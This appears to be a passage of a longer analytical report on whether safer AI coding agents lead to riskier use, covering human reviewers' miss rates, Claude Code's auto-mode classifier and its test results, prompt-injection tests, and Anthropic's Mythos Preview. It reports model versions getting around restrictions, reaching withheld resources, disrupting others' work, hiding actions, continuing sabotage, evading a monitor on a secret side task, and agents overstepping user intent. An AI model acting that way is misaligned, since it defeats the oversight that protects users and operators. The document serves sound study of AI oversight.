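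Miss rates like these could cancel most of the benefit of a more careful agent. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 1 percent of them are dangerous, and its reviewer misses 10 percent of those. One dangerous action a month gets through. If a new version takes a quarter as many dangerous actions, 0.25 a month should get through at the same miss rate. But if the reviewer now misses 35 percent, about 0.88 get through, which offsets 83 percent of the expected reduction. This probably exaggerates the effect, because targets in the experiments typically went from appearing in half of the pictures to a few percent, a much larger drop than from 1 to 0.25 percent.

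However, people can keep getting worse at spotting a target as it goes from rare to very rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players were looking for 78 kinds of item at once, and some of the rarest may also have been harder to see.

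### Drivers with partial automation

Some cars can steer and keep their distance from other traffic but still need the driver to watch the road. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports on a study that followed 20 Massachusetts drivers for about a month. The researchers later corrected their results, which now cover only the ten people who drove a Volvo S90. After a month with the car's Pilot Assist system, these drivers were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as fiddling with electronics, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

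Ten drivers are too few for precise ratios. A follow-up study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, observed 29 more people over four weeks. In two of the three groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist increased from the first two weeks to the last two. The third group did both often from the start, so its drivers had not needed weeks of good experience to relax.

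Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, found less cause for concern. They filmed 30 commuters for six to eight weeks and had them drive without automation one day a week for comparison. Automation did not significantly increase fatigue or fidgeting, and drivers tended to take control when conditions were demanding. But the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by, and such warnings often mean that a driver has let go of the wheel or looked away. Taking over in bad weather also doesn't protect drivers from a failure on a clear day, when they have no reason to expect one.

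Interviews with Tesla owners suggest that mistakes can keep people alert. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, drivers described becoming complacent with standard Autopilot, and someone reportedly went 44 miles without looking up. The interviews gave no evidence of complacency with FSD Beta, which Tesla was still testing. Perhaps it made mistakes often enough to keep drivers alert, which would fit the flight simulator results.

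### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In a study comparing approval prompts with auto mode, Anthropic tested how well people catch a coding agent's dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

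The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

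A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. In this experiment, testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands it missed.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed the same. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start.

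The testers also had little reason to read carefully. They were not working on their own code, and a command that deletes files may look harmless in an environment created only for a study. A developer who could lose a week's work would probably refuse more of these commands. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the check doing well. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have blocked in the same sessions. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100 percent but got no work done. These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but the true figures would have to be very different to change the outcome. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands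 in their own projects, they would still miss about 59 percent.

Each tester saw exactly one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people are less likely to catch one when an agent is more careful. Testing that would require showing dangerous commands to some testers more often than to others.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code on GitHub over seven months in 2025. On GitHub, an agent or a person proposes changes to a project in a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The data covered 11,429 reviews, and each person had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests.

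Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the rise was larger, from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The change differed by agent:

| Agent | Reviewers | Approval rate, earlier half | Change in later half, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
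|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only the rise for Copilot is clearly different from zero. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65 percent became more approving and 35 percent became stricter, so experience with agents does not make everyone more lenient. Some of the change in both directions must be chance, because the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews. With eight or nine reviews in each half, one extra approval changes the rate by about 12 points.

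Yu and colleagues tried to tell whether reviewers approved more because the agents' code had improved, which would justify their trust, or out of habit. They reasoned that reviewers with justified trust would inspect the code as closely as before, while those acting from habit would inspect it less. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Those whose rates rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rates hardly changed wrote slightly more. Yu and colleagues therefore judged habit the better explanation, though they did not rule out justified trust.

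Comments are a poor measure of inspection, however, because a reviewer who reads closely and finds no fault may just click "approve". Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read just as closely. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after the agent opened the pull request compared with 3.9, but Yu and colleagues think this probably reflects a growing backlog, not slower reading.

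Yu and colleagues also found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell while approval of agents' work rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. The difference could reflect growing trust in agents, but it could also reflect better agents. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because a person's later reviews necessarily have later dates. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time, and all four agents received updates in 2025.

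### When the code looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code so they knew which code was bad. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Many said they checked less when a task mattered little or time was short, and one described checking less after repeated success: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden fault in the other two. In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

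Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the required tests, so someone who counted only whether people had reviewed the code would have recorded oversight in nearly every task. But often participants just reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, a participant's own test exposed the fault and the participant did not realise it.

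A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the code in the task just before had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in that order, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a more careful agent would remove the small failures that prompt people to look closely, as in the levee effect.

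Participants also fixed more of the hidden faults in the second half of the session (51 percent, up from 28 percent) after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Practice may account for some of this. In visual search, feedback made people miss more because it mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find, but here many participants learned from it that they had missed something. Four of the six tasks contained a fault of some kind, though, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent goes months without a serious mistake.

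### Can reviewing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, besides losing attention, people lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge also argued. They think a developer who hands most programming to an agent gradually becomes less able to judge its code, and that beginners may never learn enough to judge it.

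Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even less careful. Nobody has yet shown this happening with agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which demands much more attention. Another objection is that better explanations from agents would solve the problem. They accept that explanations can help, but note that people seldom read them closely and that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust.

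Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own accounts. *Looks Fine to Me* supports only part of the argument. Skill helped, since advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 percent. But people with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others. The groups were small, and one session can't show whether someone's skills have declined over the years.

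Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the objection that safer AI systems will need less oversight, and reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. But the objection has some force even for modest improvements, because there is a limit to how much harm inattention can add. A reviewer who already misses half of all dangerous actions can at worst miss all of them, which doubles the share missed. If the agent takes a tenth as many dangerous actions, total harm still falls to a fifth of what it was, provided nothing else changes.

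### What a weak check is worth

By the harm identity, an operator who drops a weak review loses little safety. The agent with 1,000 actions a month, 1 percent of them dangerous, attempts 10 dangerous actions. If its reviewer catches 13.6 percent of them, as the testers did, about 8.6 get through. If the agent becomes four times as careful, 2.5 get through without review, compared with 2.2 with it. Dropping review therefore offsets only about 5 percent of the gain from the agent's added care.

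An average catch rate hides differences between reviewers. A database specialist who sees three prompts a week, all for changes to a live system, may catch far more than a tester on the sixtieth prompt of a session. Besides catching dangerous actions, review lets developers correct an agent that has misunderstood the task, which is mostly why they step in.

But if most reviewers perform anything like the testers, human approval was never much protection, and the operator's safety came mainly from the agent's caution, its limited access and the backups. An operator who doesn't know this may connect an agent to a live database because someone approves every command. That raises the possible loss while relying on a check that stops only about one dangerous command in seven. This operator is probably exposed to more severe harm than one who has switched off the approval prompts but keeps the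 agent in a test copy, even though requiring approval looks stricter.

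## What changed when Claude Code replaced approval prompts with an automatic check?

In 2026 Anthropic replaced the approval prompts in Claude Code with auto mode, first as an option and then as the default. Auto mode replaces the human reviewer with an automatic one but doesn't make the agent itself more careful. This lowers m in the harm identity if the new reviewer misses fewer dangerous actions. It also lets people give the agent more work and leave it alone for longer, which raises N. Anthropic has published figures on both effects, which allow a rough estimate of how much extra use would cancel the gain.

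### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. It offered the mode as a safer alternative to the setting that skips all permission checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. In the first week of June, Anthropic made auto mode available, again as an option, to customers who run Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services (Anthropic, 2026).

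On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. Large companies followed about six weeks later, when Anthropic extended the default to terminal and code-editor sessions "on every plan and provider", unless someone had chosen another mode (release notes, 28 September). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the same default as of 12 November. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before doing the same for their organizations.

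According to *Permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, some sessions still start with manual approval, including those at organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. From 29 September, some sessions started by a script, with nobody present to answer a prompt, also began in auto mode. Anthropic returned them to manual mode in a later version, in which an action that needs approval fails unless someone has approved it in advance.

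OpenAI added a similar setting, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in late April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approval prompts and full access. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on the files and networks it can reach, and asks before going beyond them. With Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox limits stay the same. Users can still give Codex more work once the prompts are gone. In May, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer.

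### How an action passes through auto mode

Before the agent acts, Claude Code applies any rules the user has written, which can forbid a kind of action, require a prompt for it or allow it. In auto mode, narrow rules stay in force, such as one that allows a single test command. The broadest rules, such as those that allow every shell command or anything run through Python, are suspended until the user leaves auto mode. About half of users had written such a broad rule by June, and Anthropic says that leaving these rules active would let the most damaging commands skip the automatic check.

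If no rule already allows or blocks an action, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project. Developers can usually see and undo these edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action. This includes most shell commands, requests to websites, and changes to files outside the project.

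The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass, but if one is flagged, the classifier runs a second stage on the same information and reasons before giving a verdict.

The classifier judges what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Its default instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying or leaking data, turning off security logs, running code from unknown sources and interfering with other people's jobs. A user's request can override most of these blocks, but only if it names the specific action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. No request can override the block on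 sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both in a test, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

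After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run.

Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that would break them. It rereads these limits from the conversation at every check, so compaction can remove them. Summer Yue believed this had happened to her instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

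Auto mode affects the agent as well as its reviewer. It nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though Claude still asks if the user's request depends on it. An agent that guesses instead of asking may attempt more actions that the user doesn't want. That would raise p, the chance that an action is dangerous, while the classifier lowers m.

Anthropic has also changed what auto mode allows. According to the rules Willison quoted on launch day in March, auto mode blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch because this skips the usual review. Auto mode now allows such pushes by default, though it still checks their content and blocks force-pushes. Anthropic has made other rules stricter, for example by blocking the agent from reading credentials that belong to the computer rather than to the agent's task. A company that assessed auto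 mode in March would have been running it under different permissions by November, even if nobody had changed a setting.

### The first error rates

Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone further than the user wanted. The third contained 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

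| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage reduced false blocks from about 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but it also let more than twice as many overeager actions through. Anthropic wanted to avoid bringing back the interruptions that had led people to skip permission checks, which the first stage alone might have done. Anthropic therefore gave up some of the available protection for convenience before any user had changed their behaviour.

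The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. With sampling error alone, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to.

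Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to attack the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier also caught more of the attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests the fix was not limited to known examples. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

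Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models themselves. With full access, 19.03 percent succeeded against the OpenAI model, so it depended much more on its reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

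Customer records are harder to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check is working, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false block.

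### Harm in real sessions

Tests like these measure how often the classifier makes mistakes, but not how much harm reaches users. To assess that harm, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it.

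Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A score of 7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This is better evidence than the tester experiment in one respect, because people were doing their own work and the harm was real. But Anthropic did not report how many sessions it graded, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. The comparison also leaves out sessions that bypassed all permission checks, even though Anthropic first designed auto mode for the people who ran them.

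Some commands in the manual group may also have run without human review. A user in manual mode with a broad allow-rule sees no prompt for the commands that rule covers, and auto mode sets such rules aside. Part of the difference between 6.3 and 2.4 percent could therefore come from checking commands that nobody checked before. That would be a benefit of auto mode, but it would not show that the classifier is better than a person who reads the prompt.

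### How much extra use would cancel the gain?

By the break-even rule, use would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 (6.3 ÷ 2.4) to cancel a fall from 6.3 to 2.4 percent. Suppose the safety system flags 1,000 sessions with manual approval, and 63 of them contain serious unintended harm. In auto mode, 24 of 1,000 flagged sessions would contain such harm, and it would take 2,625 flagged sessions to reach 63.

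Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. If flagged sessions also rose by 25 percent, from 1,000 to 1,250, about 30 would contain serious harm, 6 more than with unchanged use. The switch to auto mode would have prevented 39 harmful sessions with unchanged use, so the extra use would offset about 15 percent of that reduction. This is close to the estimated offset for NASCAR drivers between 1972 and 1993.

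Pull requests are a poor measure of how much an agent does. One pull request can take ten actions or a thousand, and an agent can do a lot of work, including dangerous work, without opening a pull request. Enthusiastic developers may also have been more productive and quicker to adopt auto mode, in which case auto mode did not cause the whole 25 percent difference. The figure also covers companies, while the data on harm come from accounts that agreed to share their data, and the two groups of users may be quite different.

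Anthropic also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours on large tasks. At Adobe, for example, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries and hand engineers the finished pull requests. A developer who used to supervise one session at a time might now leave three running. If all developers did this and the safety system flagged the same share of sessions, the 1,000 flagged sessions would become 3,000, and 72 of them would contain serious harm, more than the 63 under manual approval.

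Longer sessions could also raise the 2.4 percent figure, which reflects the mix of session lengths in May and June, before auto mode became the default. If the average session became twice as long and the chance of harm doubled with it, the rate would be 4.8 percent, and use would have to grow by a factor of only 1.3 to cancel the gain.

The estimate of 2.6 holds only if Anthropic's safety system flags the same share of sessions in both modes. Anthropic has not published those shares. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on them.

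| How often the system flags auto mode sessions, compared with manual ones | Growth in sessions that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 5.3 times |
| Equally often | 2.6 times |
| Twice as often | 1.3 times |
| 2.6 times as often | No growth needed |

The percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm could easily differ between the two modes. A session that runs for hours contains more actions that might trigger a flag. If the system also flags sessions for actions that the classifier blocked, it would flag many auto mode sessions in which nothing harmful happened. The percentage with serious harm would then be lower in auto mode even if users were no safer. The table also assumes that unflagged sessions contain no serious harm, or at least that the system misses harm equally often in both modes.

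The estimate also assumes that the two groups of users are alike. In May and June auto mode was still optional, so its users had chosen it or worked for a company that had. They may have been experienced developers with good backups and well-organised projects, who would have had fewer serious accidents in any mode. Or they may have been people who used to skip permission checks and generally took more risks, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. The Munich taxi experiment avoided this problem by assigning the brakes at random.

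The way Anthropic introduced the default offers a partial solution. For about six weeks after 14 August, Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on individual and Team plans but not on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic could compare how serious harm per user changed in the two groups, as researchers did with driving in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia. This measure would include the effect of extra sessions, which the percentages leave out. Enterprise customers differ from the others in many ways, but the comparison would depend on changes within each group rather than on who had chosen auto mode.

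Each session can also become more dangerous. With 25 percent more sessions, the remaining gain would disappear if the average loss in a harmful session rose about 2.1-fold. An operator could cause that by connecting the agent to more valuable systems. An incident inside Anthropic shows how large that loss can be. During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier blocked the commands. An agent with access to a single project could not have attempted this, and if the classifier had missed it, the damage would have been far greater than in the average harmful session.

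### Who gains and who loses

Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on what they did before. If an agent attempts 10 overeager actions, auto mode would let through about 1.7. A user who skips all checks would let through all 10, and one who reviews prompts like the testers would let through about 8.6. But a careful user who catches 95 percent would let through only 0.5, so switching to auto mode would more than triple the number. On these figures, a reviewer has to catch more than 83 percent of overeager actions to do better than auto mode.

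Anthropic acknowledged this when it published the error rates. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It said auto mode was meant for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the small added safety is worth. Five months after launch, it made auto mode the default for users on individual and Team plans who had not chosen another setting. By then it had data from the tester experiment and the field suggesting that few people review carefully.

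The new default affected these groups differently. Users who had set Claude Code to bypass permission checks kept that setting and were asked once whether to switch, so those with the most to gain from auto mode had to choose it themselves. Users with broad allow-rules but no chosen mode gained protection automatically, because auto mode set those rules aside. Careful reviewers had probably never explicitly chosen manual approval, since it was already the default, so their new sessions started in auto mode. To restore manual approval, they had to notice the message about the change and switch back.

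This also makes later usage data harder to interpret, because most people who now work without prompts may never have considered whether the agent is careful. Anthropic made the decision for them, citing the classifier's safety results as one reason. If this is risk compensation, it occurred mainly at Anthropic.

Independent critics have mostly objected to relying on a language model for protection. On launch day Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argued that AI-based defences against prompt injection are unreliable because they may not give the same answer each time. He would rather run agents in a sandbox that limits their access to files and networks with fixed rules. These rules don't depend on interpreting what the user wanted, so a sandbox can't make the classifier's most common mistake. But it can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for the job.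 For example, a sandbox that lets an agent edit a database can't stop it from deleting rows the user wants to keep.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber agreed with Willison that fixed limits are needed but was more favourable to auto mode. It argued that for many users the realistic alternative was no check at all, so even a classifier that misses about one dangerous action in six is an improvement. It recommended combining the classifier with fixed limits such as sandboxes, partly because sandboxes can fail too. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had found that advanced models could reliably escape from badly configured sandboxes.

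Anthropic's advice has become less restrictive since the launch. In March it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a missed action can do little damage. In August, when it announced the new default, it asked users only to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. By then the classifier had improved, and Anthropic had collected evidence that it did better than most human reviewers. But a lower miss rate doesn't limit L the way isolation does. A developer who followed the March advice and then stopped isolating the agent in August could let fewer harmful actions through but lose more from each one.

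## Can the most careful model carry the most risk?

Auto mode gave Claude Code a new reviewer but did not make the agent itself more careful. In April 2026 Anthropic described a case closer to the original hypothesis, in which the model became more careful but the company still judged it riskier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a collection of test results and incident reports, describes the model as the best aligned the company had released. Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions, including traits such as caution and honesty. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

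Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected partners who maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It did this mainly because of the model's skill at hacking, not in response to the alignment risk.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic explained the two statements by comparing mountain guides. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most remote parts of the mountain. Anthropic wrote that these increases in scope and ability "can more than cancel out an increase in caution", which would be a backfire.

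Suppose a novice guide leads walks up an easy hill, and one client in 10,000 dies. A seasoned guide would lose one client in 40,000 on the same hill, but people hire the seasoned guide for a rock face, where one client in 2,000 dies. The seasoned guide is four times as safe as the novice on the same ground, yet the seasoned guide's clients are five times as likely to die, because the rock face is so much more dangerous than the hill.

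Anthropic lists three ways that greater capability raised the risk from Mythos Preview. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, which raises L in the harm identity. It often chooses methods that an average user would not expect, which makes casual supervision harder and raises m. People also have a reason to give it more powerful tools and watch it less closely, because they can get more out of it that way. Doing so can raise N, m and L together.

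### How careful was Mythos Preview?

To measure caution, Anthropic placed several models partway through tasks that were hard to finish without side effects. The models were under time pressure, could not ask a person for guidance, and had a tempting but destructive way to finish that nobody had authorised. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3 percent of the time. It was ineffective in another 0.5 percent, for example by giving up without looking for a safe alternative, so its low rate of destructive actions did not come from refusing to work. Anthropic calls this a significant improvement over all its earlier models, but it shows the rates for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only in a chart.

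In that test a second model invented the result of each command. Anthropic also ran a test using real Claude Code sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that action and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive one less often, whichever model the session came from. The size of the gap depended heavily on which sessions Anthropic used, so the test can't establish how much more careful Mythos Preview was. But both models faced the same situations with the same access, so wider permissions can't explain the difference.

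Neither test had revealed the model's worst behaviour. Anthropic's staff began using early versions on 24 February, and the company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with versions before the final one. In most, the model pushed past an obstacle to finish a task, for instance by getting around a restriction or disrupting other people's work. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic then added training that penalised such behaviour. It reports no equally severe misbehaviour by the final model, which still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

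Anthropic had held the first early version back for a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it as an agent. The reviewers found no sign of hidden goals and cleared it. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, because it was rare and tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a test. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It had measured p under easier conditions than the agent would later face, like an operator who tests an agent without the live database.

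Mythos Preview was also not the most careful model in every test. An outside tester gave two unreleased versions of it records of AI research in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the work. The later version continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. Neither version started sabotage unprompted.

### Greater ability or wider use?

A careful model could be riskier for two reasons. Its greater ability can make each failure worse, and its greater usefulness and trustworthiness in people's eyes can lead them to give it more permissions and work. Only the second is risk compensation. To separate the two, we can imagine giving the new model exactly the same permissions and workload as the old one. Any added harm that remained would come from its greater ability.

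Suppose an old model fails 10 times a year and each failure does 1 unit of harm. A new model fails a quarter as often on the same work, but its greater skill doubles the harm from each failure. If the operator gives it the same amount of work, expected harm falls from 10 units a year to 5. If the operator gives it three times as much work, expected harm rises to 15, and risk compensation is responsible for the backfire. But if greater skill had made each failure five times as harmful, expected harm would have risen to 12.5 even with the same amount of work, so the change would have backfired without any risk compensation.

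Anthropic's documents contain evidence for both mechanisms:

| What Anthropic reports about Mythos Preview | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences | Greater ability, or wider access |
| Early versions reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld | Greater ability |
| Staff saw better behaviour and accordingly used the model more broadly, with less supervision | Wider use, at least partly from trust |
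| People used it more autonomously than any earlier model | Wider use, for unstated reasons |
| More incidents occurred, mainly because the scope of use had grown | Wider use, for unstated reasons |
| Risk was higher because of increased capabilities | Greater ability, possibly including the uses it made worthwhile |

The early versions that reached withheld resources weaken the guide comparison. A client who hires a seasoned guide for an easy hill stays on that hill, but an agent that can break through a restriction may gain access its operator never granted. Keeping the old permissions would therefore not fully control the risk.

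The clearest evidence of risk compensation is Anthropic's statement about how its own staff use the model. Anthropic wrote that it had seen "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" and had "accordingly" come to use the model quite broadly, often with more powerful tools and less human contact than earlier models had. This describes the first three links of the chain, from greater caution to wider permissions.

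However, the phrase "reliability and alignment" covers both ability and caution. Staff liked the model because it completed harder tasks more reliably, and they might have given as much freedom to a less careful model of equal skill. Anthropic also gives no figures for how permissions changed. The statement is still better evidence of motive than usage records, because in it the operator gives a reason.

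The best evidence for the last link, exposure, is the number of incidents, which rose even though the final model was less reckless in tests. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour by early versions. But Anthropic had also improved its monitoring since releasing Opus 4.6, and closer monitoring finds more incidents even if nothing else changes. The count of a few dozen is also hard to interpret without knowing how much work the model did.

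Very low rates can still produce many incidents. Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses. At exactly that rate, a million responses would contain 100 attempts. If a new version halved the rate but staff used it ten times as much, there would be 500 attempts. Most such attempts are harmless, and Anthropic says many were ineffective, but each one could lead to something worse.

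### What "very low, but higher" means

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers the risk that a model will misuse its access inside a powerful organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself to an outside computer. It excludes honest mistakes, such as deleting a customer database because of a misunderstanding.

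The exposure operators experience could therefore rise or fall without changing the rating. "Very low" is also not a number, so an offset can't be calculated from it.

How people use a model affects the rating. Anthropic considers this kind of harm very unlikely when people closely review and revise a model's work, and more likely when models carry out important technical work with very little oversight. Inside the company, Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent, sometimes without frequent human contact and occasionally with access to fairly sensitive systems. Although it could not manage access controls, it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was considering, so the company could no longer rule them out based on limited access alone.

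The rating also rose because Mythos Preview was harder to assess. In a test that asked models to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when writing out long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. A model that is better at hiding things can more easily pass a safety test it should have failed, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. A cautious assessor may therefore raise the rating even if the model is no more dangerous.

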